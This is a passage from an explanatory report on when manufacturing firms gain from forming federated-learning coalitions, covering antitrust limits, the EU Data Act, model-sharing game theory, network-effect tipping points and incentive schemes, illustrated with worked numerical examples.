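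In 2023 the agencies also withdrew their 1996 statements on health care, whose thresholds companies in other industries had used as a rule of thumb. The statements protected certain surveys of prices and costs if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, none with more than 25 per cent of the total. The ten machining firms would have met the limits on the number of contributors and their shares, since the largest holds 15 per cent of the records.

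The underlying law has not changed. Price-fixing is illegal whatever the justification, while courts judge most other collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply this rule to qualifying joint research, and limits damages if the partners notify the agencies. It does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices that the project does not reasonably need.

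A coalition can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Several antitrust experts recommended such letters in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a new antitrust exemption. The Chamber had asked them about AI companies agreeing to slow the release of new capabilities, which restrains competition far more directly than a shared tool-wear model does. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

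The Justice Department accused RealPage, a company whose software recommends apartment rents, of basing its recommendations on competing landlords' confidential data. The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage train its models on such data only once the data are at least twelve months old, which gives a rough idea of what the department will accept. A similar delay would do little harm to a spindle model, because bearings fail in much the same way from one year to the next, but it would make a model of current prices much less useful.

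### Who controls a machine's data?

A modern milling machine may send its readings to its maker, so a machining firm may not have access to its own machine's data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights over the data to the machine's user (the machining firm) and to the "data holder" (usually the maker). The Act (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) divides these rights as follows.

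| | Machining firm | Machine maker |
|---|---|---|
| May | Obtain readily available data free of charge and have them sent to a third party | Use non-personal data under a contract with the firm |
| May not | Use the data to develop a competing machine, or to study the maker's finances and production methods | Use the data to gain insights that could weaken the firm's market position, or pass non-personal data to others except to fulfil its contract with the firm |

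The ten firms could therefore train a spindle-failure model on data they obtained from the maker. The ban on competing products covers machines, so the firms could probably use the model to compete with the maker's own maintenance service. Ranking different makers' spindles by reliability could lead to a dispute over whether the firms were studying a maker's production methods. A maker that wanted to coordinate the coalition would need a contract with each firm covering the use of that firm's data.

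Readings can also contain the maker's trade secrets. The maker must identify these and agree with the user on safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the secret data if they cannot agree or if the user breaks the agreement. In exceptional circumstances, it can also refuse a particular request if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards. The user can challenge the decision before a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency.

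These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that the package would let a maker refuse access when there is a high risk that companies from countries with weaker protection would obtain its secrets unlawfully, but the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) describes the existing rule on refusals as unchanged in substance. In the European Parliament, the draft opinion for the legal affairs committee would delete the new grounds for refusal. Some industry groups want much stronger protection, and a paper by SP ČR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, calls for excluding trade secrets from the Act altogether.

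The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany objected mainly that the position protected trade secrets too weakly, according to Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Austria had also asked for easier use of non-personal product data for AI (APA-OTS, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the existing rules on trade secrets stay in force until the two sides agree. A broader right to refuse would protect machine makers but could leave machining firms with less data to train on, especially if the coalition had members or a coordinator outside the EU.

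## When does a firm do better alone or in a smaller group?

A coalition can give a firm a worse model than it already had, even if joining is free and legal. Tools wear out faster in titanium than in aluminium, so a model trained on both kinds of work may be inaccurate for each. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out when such differences make joining a mistake. They chose a very simple task, estimating a single average, so they could calculate each firm's expected error exactly.

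Suppose each firm wants to know how many minutes its cutting tools last on average. Tool lifetimes within a firm have variance s², and the true averages of different firms have variance σ². A firm that has measured n tools can use its own average or join a group and use the group's average. It wants the smallest expected squared error for its own tools, and it ignores joining costs and competition.

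### Firms with equal amounts of data

A firm on its own has an expected error of s²/n, because its n tools may happen to be unusually good or bad. In a group of K firms with n records each, this noise falls to s²/(Kn), but the group's average is also the wrong target. It differs from the firm's own true average by (K−1)/K of the firm's own deviation and 1/K of each other firm's deviation. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives the error from this mismatch:

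```
σ² × [(K−1)²/K² + (K−1)/K²] = σ² × (K−1)/K
```

The two errors to compare are therefore

```
alone:         s²/n
in the group:  s²/(K·n) + σ² × (K−1)/K
```

Subtracting s²/(Kn) from both expressions leaves (s²/n) × (K−1)/K for the firm alone and σ² × (K−1)/K for the group. The factor (K−1)/K cancels, so the firm does better in the group only if n is below s²/σ², whatever the size of the group.

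K cancels because the group's error is a weighted average of s²/n and σ², and each new member moves it closer to σ². This lowers the error for firms whose error alone is above σ² and raises it for those below.

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 minutes for lifetimes within a firm and 1 minute for the firms' averages. Then s² is 100, σ² is 1 and the threshold is 100 records per firm. If ten firms with 50 records each form a group, each firm's error falls from 2.0 to 1.1. If they have 200 records each, it rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Firms with equal amounts of data all prefer the same arrangement, so the only core-stable outcome is that they all join together if they are below the threshold and all stay alone if they are above it.

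The ten machining firms have about four spindle failures each, so they would gain from a common failure model unless firms differed from each other more than half as much as spindles within a firm do (measured by standard deviation). They might do better alone with a model of normal vibration, because each has years of vibration readings.

Firms can estimate σ² by comparing their local averages, whose variance should be about σ² + s²/n. For example, if s² is 100 and firms with 50 records each find that their averages have a variance of 3, noise accounts for 100/50 = 2 of it, so σ² is about 1. With only ten firms, this estimate is rough.

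Donahue and Kleinberg assume that a firm does not know how unusual it is. Manufacturers often do know, since they know which machines they run and which materials they cut. Suppose that four firms with 200 records each all cut titanium, and that the variance between their averages is only 0.25. The threshold among these four is 400 records, so a group of four would cut their error from 0.5 to 0.31, even though a group of ten more varied firms would have raised it. A coalition that admits less and less similar firms may reach a point where newcomers do harm, a kind of network effect that *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) analyses. (Firms may also form small groups to keep rivals out, but here they care only about the model.)

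### Firms with unequal amounts of data

When the coordinator weights firms by their number of records, the largest firm pulls the model towards itself. If N is the group's total number of records, the error of firm j is

```
s²/N + σ² × [(N − n_j)² + sum of the other firms' n_i²] / N²
```

Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with s² = 10 and σ² = 1, so the threshold is 10 records. Two small firms have 5 records each and one large firm has 25.

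| Grouping | First small firm | Second small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Small firms together | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Second small firm with the large one | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large firm would like exactly one small partner, which would add a few records without shifting the average much. But each small firm prefers to join the other small firm, because a model weighted five-sixths toward the large firm would fit its own data badly. The only stable grouping is the two small firms together and the large firm alone.

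If no firm has more records than the threshold, a coalition of everyone is core-stable. If every firm has more, they all stay alone. When some firms are below the threshold (small) and others above it (large), Donahue and Kleinberg show how to find a grouping that no single firm would leave for another group willing to take it. They put all the small firms together and add large ones for as long as the large ones gain. If the small firms would then do worse than they would without the large firms, the large firms all stay out.

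Several firms might still break away together from such a grouping. In one example, with s² = 100 and σ² = 1, the procedure puts 70 firms with 11 records each in a group with three firms that have 106 each, while at least four more large firms stay outside. If 68 of the small firms left to form a new group with four of those outsiders, the small firms' error would fall from 1.107 to 1.105 and the outsiders' from 0.9434 to 0.9431. These gains are so small that the cost of drawing up a new contract would probably keep the original group together.

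### How far stable groupings fall short of the best total

A trade association or government might care more about the total error across all firms than about any one firm's. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, added up the firms' errors, weighting each by its number of records. To find the grouping with the lowest total, one starts with every firm alone and adds them to a single group, smallest first, stopping at the first firm that would lose by joining. This works because, in their model, a firm working alone gains by joining a group exactly when doing so lowers the total.

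A firm in a group may still prefer a different one. Take three firms with 1, 8 and 15 records, again with s² = 10 and σ² = 1. Their total error, weighted by number of records, is lowest, at 21.78, when the two smaller firms work together and the largest works alone. But if the smallest firm switched to the largest, its error would fall from 2.69 to 2.38, and the largest firm's error would fall too. The middle firm cannot stop the switch, which leaves it alone and raises its error from 1.14 to 1.25. The new grouping is the only stable one, although its total is slightly higher, at 21.88.

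That is only 0.45 per cent above the lowest total error. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that any stable grouping has at most nine times the lowest total error, and they give no example that comes near that limit. When all firms are above the threshold, every stable grouping has the lowest total error. Imposing a grouping can be much worse, because forcing all firms together, or keeping them all apart, can produce a total error any number of times the lowest. A government that wants better models would therefore do better to let firms choose their partners than to require one national coalition.

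### Mixing the shared model with a local one

A firm does not have to use the shared model unchanged. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own records, or mix its estimate with the local model's. Researchers call both methods personalisation. In the version of mixing that Donahue and Kleinberg analyse, a firm uses

```
w × local estimate + (1 − w) × shared estimate
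```

and chooses w itself. The best w is always below 1, so every firm's expected error falls at least slightly if it joins. For firms with equal amounts of data, the best w is n/(n + s²/σ²), which gives the two estimates equal weight at the threshold. The table shows the errors in a group of ten with s² = 100 and σ² = 1.

| Records per firm | Alone | Shared model | Best mixture | Weight on the local estimate |
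|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 91% |

The firm with 200 records now gains 30 per cent from joining, where before it lost, but the firm with 1,000 records gains only 8 per cent. If the cost of the larger firm's mistakes is proportional to its squared error, that cost would have to reach about €370,000 a year before the gain covered the €30,000 joining cost from the earlier example.

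In this example, mixing helps most at the threshold, but even there it reduces the error of the better unmixed model by less than half. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) proves a related limit for a broad class of models. However much members differ, either the plain shared model or purely local training is "minimax optimal", meaning that no method's worst-case error shrinks at a faster rate as the data grow. Personalisation can still reduce the error by a fixed proportion, as mixing does here.

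Mixing also does not stop a group from leaving. In an example from Donahue and Kleinberg, three firms have 30 records each and a fourth has 300, with s² = 10 and σ² = 1. All four do better together than alone, but the three small firms do slightly better without the large one, with an error of 0.278 instead of 0.280. If each firm can choose a separate weight for every other firm's model, the small firms' error falls to 0.269 with the large firm included. No firm then wants to exclude another, because it can give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero.

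These separate weights are hard to use with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the coordinator. The coordinator would have to compute a different weighted sum for each firm, and with ten firms, it could usually work out every firm's model from the ten sums.

### Personalisation in experiments

Experiments with more complicated models mostly agree with the theory. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020), participants with accurate local models gained nothing from the plain shared model but did gain after adapting it to their own data. Participants with poor local models gained more. For some participants, though, the shared model was such a bad starting point that the adapted version was still poor. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) reports that, averaged over all participants, a fine-tuned shared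 model beat purely local training in every setting tested, but some participants could still have done better with local training.

Fine-tuning can also fail when a firm has few records, because the model may fit their accidental features. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proposes first training only the model's last layer, then the whole model. A machining firm with four spindle failures would struggle to check whether this had worked, since it would need to hold back some of those failures for testing.

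In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) checked in each round whether each of thirty simulated members did at least as well as it would have alone, after costs and payments between members. When members held very different kinds of photograph, those using the shared model did so only 14 per cent of the time after the first hundred rounds. Giving each member its own last layer of the model, under a contract that limited members' losses after those hundred rounds, raised the figure to 88 per cent.

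On handwritten digits, the same approach reached only 43 per cent. About half the members were already at least 99 per cent accurate on their own, while the shared model was 98.5 per cent accurate, so there was very little to gain.

Meghrazi and colleagues did not count the first hundred rounds because a half-trained shared model is usually worse than a finished local one. When they instead cut members' contributions from the start to limit members' losses, all contributions fell to almost nothing within twenty rounds in nearly every run with a low limit. Early losses matter most if members use each version of the model as it arrives. A manufacturer that waits for the finished model loses only some computing and staff time in the early rounds.

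A coordinator can also try to keep members by changing their weights in a single shared model. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026), each member estimates how raising or lowering its weight would change the shared model's accuracy on its own data. It reports this to the coordinator, along with the lowest accuracy it would accept, and the coordinator looks for weights that satisfy as many members as possible. The researchers report that more members stayed and the shared model improved. But the weights must add up to one, so a larger weight for one firm means less for the others. The method also relies on members reporting honestly.

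### When some members have poor data

The quality of firms' records can also differ. A firm with broken sensors or careless labelling may gain from a coalition while making the model worse for everyone else. In *Evaluating Coalition Stability in Federated Learning Under Voluntary Client Participation*, Zal, Marchioro and Badia of the University of Padua tested how much poor data a coalition can contain before members want to leave.

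The researchers simulated ten members with about 350 training records each, using one dataset for detecting spam emails and another for recognising people's movements from worn sensors. They tried two simple models, logistic regression and decision trees, on each dataset. Joining cost nothing, and a member joined only if the coalition's accuracy was higher than its own. The researchers then checked whether each possible coalition of two or more members was a Nash equilibrium.

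When all ten members had good data, the full coalition was an equilibrium in 95 to 100 out of 100 trials, depending on the dataset and model. Smaller, less accurate coalitions were sometimes equilibria too, so members could get stuck in one. With the movement data, these smaller coalitions averaged about 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 to 76 per cent for the full coalition.

The researchers next damaged some members' data by adding noise, deleting values and changing a fifth of the labels. When more than 40 per cent of members still had good data, the full coalition was an equilibrium about 90 per cent of the time. When fewer did, the result depended on the dataset and model. The full coalition was least stable when nine of the ten members had poor data, since the one with good data had little to gain from the others. It was more stable when all ten had poor data.

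The 40 per cent threshold is probably too optimistic for manufacturers. Zal and colleagues tested every model on the members' combined test data, but a manufacturer cares about its own machines, and its local model may do much better on those. They also considered only members who join or leave one at a time. If five of ten firms have good data, each may prefer the full coalition to working alone, but all five might do better by leaving together.

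## How can a better shared model bring in new members?

A firm that joins a coalition adds its records to the training data. If this improves the shared model, a firm that had stayed out may now find joining worthwhile, and its records may improve the model enough to attract another. Each departure can likewise weaken the model and give the remaining members less reason to stay. Hu and colleagues study this feedback as a "network effects game". The term comes from the economics of products such as telephones, which become more useful to each owner as more people get one.

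### The feedback loop

In Hu and colleagues' model, firms decide again and again whether to belong to the coalition:

1. All firms expect the coalition to have a certain size.
2. Each firm works out what it would gain from the shared model at that size. It joins, or stays, if the gain is at least as large as its joining cost.
3. The firms see how many have joined and expect that number next time.

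A coalition size is a self-fulfilling equilibrium if expecting it makes it come true. The equilibrium is stable if the coalition returns to it after a small disturbance. At a tipping point, losing one member leads more firms to leave, and gaining one leads more to join. An empty coalition, as in the earlier example, is always self-fulfilling. Hu and colleagues prove that the process settles at a self-fulfilling equilibrium as long as a larger coalition never reduces any firm's gain.

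In the simplest case, every firm has n records and they all want to estimate the same average, with no differences between firms. If single records have a variance of 1, a firm's expected squared error is 1/n alone and 1/(Kn) in a coalition of K members. Its gain is therefore

```
gain = 1/n − 1/(K·n) = (1/n) × (1 − 1/K)
```

With K members, the gain is 1 − 1/K of the error the firm would have on its own. Two members halve the error, four cut it by 75 per cent and ten cut it by 90 per cent. The model leaves out competition, so L is zero.

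### Ten firms with different joining costs

Let one unit be what removing all of this error is worth to a firm each year. Suppose ten firms have joining costs of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.10 units a year.

| Expected size | Gain per member | Firms that would join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 7 |
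| 7 | 0.86 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7 |

If the firms expect a coalition of two, only the firm with a cost of 0.45 joins. It then expects to be alone, gains nothing and leaves. If they expect three members, four firms join, and the coalition grows to six and then to seven. It stops there because the eighth firm's cost of 0.95 would exceed its gain, which is less than 0.90. The tipping point lies between two and three members.

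The same ten firms, with the same data and costs, can therefore form a coalition of seven or none at all. That an industry has no coalition is poor evidence that one would not be worthwhile.

The example favors coalitions because it uses squared error, which falls quickly as records accumulate. If the firms cared instead about the typical error, which falls only with the square root of the number of records, each of K members would gain 1 − 1/√K. Ten members would then gain 0.68 each, and no coalition of any size would hold together at these costs.

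*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "domino exit" for a shock that pushes membership below the tipping point, after which the remaining members leave too. If four of the seven members left after a scare about leaked data, the remaining three would still expect a gain of 0.67, and the coalition would grow back to seven. If five left, the other two would leave as well.

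A permanent rise in costs can also end a coalition. If every firm's joining cost rose by 0.08, the coalition would lose one member. A rise of 0.12 would reduce membership from seven to five, then to four, three, one and none.

A manufacturing coalition should be harder to break up than this. Hu and colleagues assume that each firm weighs its full joining cost every time it decides whether to take part. But a member that has already paid its one-off costs compares the gain only with its recurring costs, which were half the total in the earlier example. Even if only two of the seven members remained, each would gain 0.50 for a recurring cost of at most 0.40, so both would stay. The tipping point matters most when a coalition forms, and again when members have to replace old systems or renew their contracts.

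### Paying firms to start

A coordinator can get a coalition past the tipping point by paying the first members. Hu and colleagues show that the cheapest way is to pay the firms with the lowest joining costs and stop once the coalition can grow by itself. In the example, covering the full costs of the first three firms takes 0.45 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.60 units, and the other four then join without payment. Covering the costs of all seven for a year would take 4.50 units. If a unit is worth €50,000, the coordinator would pay €80,000 instead of €225,000.

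Even €80,000 may be more than necessary. Once the first three firms have joined, each gains 0.67, which is more than joining costs any of them. They need a payment only because each doubts that the other two will join. A contract that binds nobody until three firms have signed would remove that doubt at almost no cost. To reduce payments, Hu and colleagues suggest covering only the difference between a firm's cost and the gain it expects.

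Start-up payments save little if the coalition repeatedly stops growing. In the worst case that Hu and colleagues describe, each additional firm's cost of joining exactly equals the gain at the size the coalition would reach with that firm included. The coalition then never grows on its own, and the coordinator has to pay every firm's cost in full.

Start-up payments also cannot grow the coalition beyond seven of the ten firms. An eighth firm would gain 0.875 but face a cost of 0.95, leaving it 0.075 short. Its joining would raise each existing member's gain from 0.857 to 0.875, a total increase of 0.125, so the seven could cover the shortfall and still be better off. However, they would have to pay it every year, because the eighth firm would leave as soon as they stopped.

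Such payments make sense for the group as a whole only if the new firm's joining cost is below 1. The total gain of a coalition of K members is K × (1 − 1/K) = K − 1, so each new member adds one unit, partly for itself and partly for the others. The ninth firm's joining cost is 1.00, so admitting it leaves the total gain after joining costs unchanged. The tenth firm's is 1.10, which is more than it adds. Members may also refuse to pay for, or even admit, a competitor.

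### What outsiders know about the model

In a more general version of their model, Hu and colleagues replace the formula for the gain with an "oracle" from which every firm, member or not, learns what membership is really worth to it. They concede that this is often unrealistic. A coalition knows how well the shared model predicts failures on its members' machines, but an outsider needs to know how well it would predict them on the outsider's. The outsider could test a copy, but a firm with four failure records learns little from seeing the model predict three of them. The coalition may also be reluctant to hand out copies, since a firm that already has a good model doesn't need to join to get one.

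A coalition can stop growing early if outsiders doubt the gain from joining. Suppose three firms have started, and outsiders expect only 80 per cent of the actual gain. The founders stay because they can see that the model is worth 0.67 to them. The next firm would raise the gain to 0.75 by joining, but it expects only 0.60, which is less than its cost of 0.65, so it stays out. The coalition remains at three firms instead of growing to seven, even though the model is as good as before.

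The oracle lowers the tipping point by showing an outsider what the model would be worth with the outsider's own records included. If the two firms with the lowest costs started alone, the second would leave because its gain of 0.50 is less than its cost of 0.55. But the firms with costs of 0.60 and 0.65 would each learn that joining as the third member would bring a gain of 0.67, and both would join. The coalition would then grow to seven. A coordinator that runs a trial including an applicant's data therefore has a better chance of recruiting that applicant than one that only publishes the current model's accuracy.

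*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* also criticises Hu and colleagues' assumption that all firms expect the same coalition size. Firms often don't know what others have decided, and they may guess differently. If four of the ten firms expect a coalition of seven and the rest expect no coalition, it starts with at most four members. That is enough if the four include the firms with the lowest costs, but four firms with costs of 0.80 or more would make a loss and leave.

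### When more members make the model worse

The loop also assumes that more data always help, which fails when firms differ. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, line firms up by their true averages, with the same distance Δ between neighbours. Each has n records. Its loss is a/n alone, where a is a constant that depends on the task. In a coalition of k firms, its loss is

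```
a/(k·n) + distance between the firm's average and the coalition's
```

Every equilibrium coalition, unless it is empty, is a group of neighbours in this line. Unless everyone joins or nobody gains from a partner, the coalition has 2a/(nΔ) members, rounded to a whole number. With 25 firms, 100 records each and a = 790, fifteen firms join when neighbours are 1 apart and seven when they are 2 apart. Seven also join if the distance is 1 but every firm has 200 records, because firms with better local models gain less from sharing.

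Any fifteen neighbouring firms on the line can form the coalition, so there are eleven possible coalitions, and which one forms may depend on who starts. If the line runs from firms that cut mostly aluminium to firms that cut mostly titanium, and the founders are at the titanium end, the coalition grows towards the middle and stops. The aluminium firms stay out however good the model becomes, because it is suited to work that differs from theirs.

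Yi and colleagues also let the firms decide repeatedly whether to be members, with incomplete information. They propose a simple, short-sighted rule for each firm and prove that it brings membership close to an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds without a central coordinator. So differences between firms limit the coalition's size but don't necessarily make it unstable.

*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* allows firms to differ in the number of records as well. With s² and σ² as in the tool-life example (the variances within and between firms), the model's expected error is

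```
error = (s²/K²) × (1/n_1 + ... + 1/n_K) + σ² × (K−1)/K
```

The first term is again the noise, and the second is the mismatch between firms. With s² = 100 and σ² = 1, the effect of newcomers depends on whether each has more than s²/σ² = 100 records and on how the first newcomer changes the existing model.

| Records per newcomer | First newcomer improves the model | First newcomer worsens the model |
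|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Later ones improve it too | Later ones eventually improve it |
| More than 100 | Later ones eventually worsen it | Later ones worsen it too |

Suppose a firm with 50 records starts alone, with an error of 2.00, and firms with 1,000 records join it one by one. The first three newcomers bring the error down to 1.03, 0.91 and 0.894. The fourth raises it to 0.896, and later ones push it towards 1. But the shared model would give the large firms no reason to join, because each has an error of only 0.10 alone. The paper leaves this out because it assumes that a firm without the shared model has no model, when a manufacturer could train its own.

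The top right-hand case in the table is also less worrying than it looks, because it arises from a formula that weights every member equally. If two firms with 100 records each have identical kinds of data, so that σ² is zero, their error is 0.50. Adding a newcomer with 10 records raises the error to 1.33, and it takes sixteen such newcomers to bring it back to 0.50. Federated averaging, which weights members by their number of records, would reduce the error slightly, to 0.48, with the first small newcomer. A coalition that uses equal weights instead, perhaps to hide how much each member produces, should therefore be careful about admitting very small firms.

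Differences between firms matter more, because they undermine the proof that the loop settles down. If a coalition of five attracted three more firms, and the model trained by all eight then suited three members so badly that they left, membership could swing between five and eight indefinitely. Firms would also need to know who was joining, since they could no longer judge the model's value from the number of members alone.

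Some firms could buy the finished model instead of joining. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* includes this option and uses the buyers' payments to reward members. It finds that total welfare is highest when every firm gets the model, whether by joining or buying, because extra copies cost nothing. In the ten-firm example, the three firms outside the coalition of seven could each buy the model for 0.60. Since it is worth 0.86 to each of them, each would gain 0.26, and dividing their 1.80 in payments among the seven members would give each member 0.26 more. But if the price is too low, members may do better to leave and buy the model, as the member with a cost of 0.80 would at a price of 0.50.

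### Waiting for others to go first

In Hu and colleagues' model, firms respond to the last round and do not plan ahead. Real firms may see that joining second is better than joining first. Suppose the founders need a year to set up the coalition and produce a usable model, after which it quickly grows to seven members. A firm with a cost of 0.45 would pay that amount for the first year without any benefit if it helped start the coalition. If other firms start it instead, the firm saves that money. If nobody does, it loses 0.86 − 0.45 = 0.41 for every year of delay. It will therefore hold back if it expects others to start within about a year, and the others may hold back for the same reason.

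Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but whoever waits longest gets the prize. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) contrasts it with preemption, in which moving first is an advantage. A coalition has elements of both. Latecomers avoid the unproductive first year, but founders choose the data format, define what counts as a failure and influence which materials the model fits best. If a titanium firm waits for aluminium firms to start the coalition, the coalition may be of no use to it.

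A coordinator can give manufacturers more reason to join early by rewarding them for it. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue that early joiners deserve more because they take a greater risk and encourage those who are waiting. But reducing a party's reward in proportion to its delay can deter latecomers from joining at all. In one of the paper's examples, two parties could each produce a model worth 0.2 alone, or one worth 1 together, so an equal split would give each 0.5. If one party joins four periods late and its share is divided by five, it receives 0.1. This is less than the 0.2 it would have had alone, so it would never join.

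Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring that every party gets at least as much as it could achieve alone. One of their methods treats each period as a separate collaboration among the parties present then, and adds up each party's rewards. Early members are rewarded for more periods, but latecomers still have a reason to join.

Chen and colleagues make an exception for parties whose data the others cannot do without. Two such parties receive equal rewards regardless of when they join, so that a late one does not give up because its reward has shrunk. But this removes the reward for joining early from the firms everyone else is waiting for. Rewards for joining early can also penalise firms that are slow for good reasons, such as data cleaning or legal barriers. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on shared data and left federated learning for future work.

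A coalition could also reward founders by giving them each new version of the model some months before other members. Among competitors, a head start may be worth more than a small payment. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) proposes a scheme for getting competitors to cooperate, and the order in which they receive results is central to it.

### Training a model that suits more firms

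A coordinator can also change what the training aims for. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which may benefit a few firms greatly and leave the rest worse off than with their local models. *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the model good enough for as many firms as possible. Each firm sets a requirement, for example that the shared model have a lower loss than its local one. "Global model appeal" is the share of firms whose requirement the model meets.

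A simple count of satisfied firms is hard to optimise, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count the same. Cho and colleagues replace each firm's yes or no with a smooth S-shaped curve. If g is the shared model's loss minus the firm's requirement, the firm's weight in training is

```
weight = S(g) × (1 − S(g)),   where S(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g))
```

The weight is highest, at 0.25, for a firm whose requirement the model only just meets or misses. It falls to about 0.20 at a gap of 1 in either direction, and to below 0.05 at a gap of 3. Training therefore concentrates on undecided firms and gives little weight to those that are already well served or would be very hard to satisfy.

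The researchers tested the method on photographs of clothing, divided among 100 simulated participants, and on handwritten characters, divided among 500. Starting in the tenth of 200 rounds, participants could drop out or return depending on whether the model met their requirement. The researchers also tested the finished model on new participants whose data was not used in training.

| | Accuracy, ordinary averaging | Appeal, ordinary averaging | Accuracy, new method | Appeal, new method |
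|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, participants in training | 44% | 4% | 71% | 37% |
| Clothing, new participants | 43% | 7% | 75% | 39% |
| Characters, participants in training | 35% | 2% | 57% | 25% |
| Characters, new participants | 37% | 6% | 56% | 31% |

The results for new participants matter most for growth, since they show that a model that appeals to members can also appeal to outsiders. But the new participants came from the same population as the old ones. A coalition of electronics makers could expect its model to appeal to another firm with the same inspection machine, but would have little reason to expect that of a firm with different equipment.

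Appeal is also a poor measure of how much firms gain. Cho and colleagues calculated the accuracy new participants would get if each used whichever model met its requirement, the shared one or its own. With clothing photographs, the new method raised appeal from 8 to 55 per cent, but this accuracy only from 98.53 to 98.83 per cent. Most participants already had an excellent local model, so for many of those it appealed to, the shared model was only slightly better. A firm would probably not have paid €30,000 a year for such a small gain.

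Fine-tuning can achieve much of the same effect. When new participants fine-tuned the shared model for five training steps on their own photographs, the ordinary model's appeal rose from 8 to 39 per cent, while the new method's rose from 55 to 56 per cent. A special training method should therefore help less in a coalition whose members all fine-tune the model.

Yashwanth and colleagues observed the loop running backward in their experiments. The first shared model averaged very different local models and did worse than many of them, so members rejected it. The coordinator then received fewer updates, the next model was worse still, and more members rejected it. With ordinary averaging, participation fell below 12 per cent on two collections of photographs. Participation was between 51 and 54 per cent in all six experiments with their new method, which adjusts each member's weight to keep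 that member's accuracy above a level it will accept. With a related method by Cho and colleagues, participation was between 2 and 40 per cent.

The researchers also tried ordinary averaging with five compulsory rounds at the start. In one experiment, this raised the shared model's accuracy from 17 to 48 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the new method. Across the six experiments, the compulsory rounds alone achieved 62 to 97 per cent of the new method's improvement. This is the best experimental support for start-up payments, because a brief period of compulsory participation had a lasting effect. Yashwanth and colleagues point out that a coordinator would need money or legal authority to get companies to take part in those rounds.

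Leaving and returning are easier in these simulations than they are for companies. Members could leave or return in any round without penalty, and the coordinator kept using the last updates from absent members. Even under these conditions, nearly half the members rejected the model in a typical round. A manufacturer that has cancelled its contract cannot return in the next round, and it may insist that the coalition stop using its updates.

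### Benefits other than accuracy

Later members can also join more cheaply by reusing the early members' data format, conversion programs and contract. In the earlier cost example, halving the €20,000 for data formats and the €15,000 for legal work would cut a later member's joining cost from €30,000 to about €25,600 a year, or by 15 per cent.

A saving of this size could restart growth after better accuracy had stopped attracting firms. In the ten-firm example, it would reduce the eighth firm's cost from 0.95 to 0.81 and the ninth's from 1.00 to 0.85. Both are below the gain of 0.86 that a coalition of seven already offers, so both firms would join without payment from the others. The tenth firm's cost would still be too high, at 0.94. The founders would have to document their work well enough for others to use it, which takes time they might prefer to spend on their own machines. A machine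 supplier or an independent coordinator has a stronger motive to do this, because it can use the same contract and software with every new customer.

Reusable tools help only after somebody has built them, but benefits that do not depend on other members can help a coalition start. Kim and colleagues show that there is no tipping point if any change in expected membership leads to a smaller change in actual membership. The coalition then ends up at the same size whatever its starting size, but it ends up with no members if no firm would join an empty coalition. To grow from nothing, it must offer something that a few firms want even without partners. A supplier could, for example, include monitoring software in the price of a milling machine. The first buyer would install it to monitor its own spindles, and would then have the connection it needed to train a model with others.

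## Why would a firm help improve its rivals' models?

When rivals join the same coalition, each firm gets a better model, but so do its competitors. Whether this raises a firm's profit depends largely on how it uses the model. A model that predicts spindle failures lowers the cost of making parts, and the customers who buy the parts never see it. But if a machine maker sells a model with its machines, for instance to warn owners of breakdowns, customers compare it with other suppliers' models when deciding what to buy. Economic models give nearly opposite results for the two cases.

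These models quantify L, the profit a firm loses to rivals that the coalition has strengthened. They mostly leave out the joining cost, so a firm that gains from joining in these models may still lose overall.

### When the model lowers production costs
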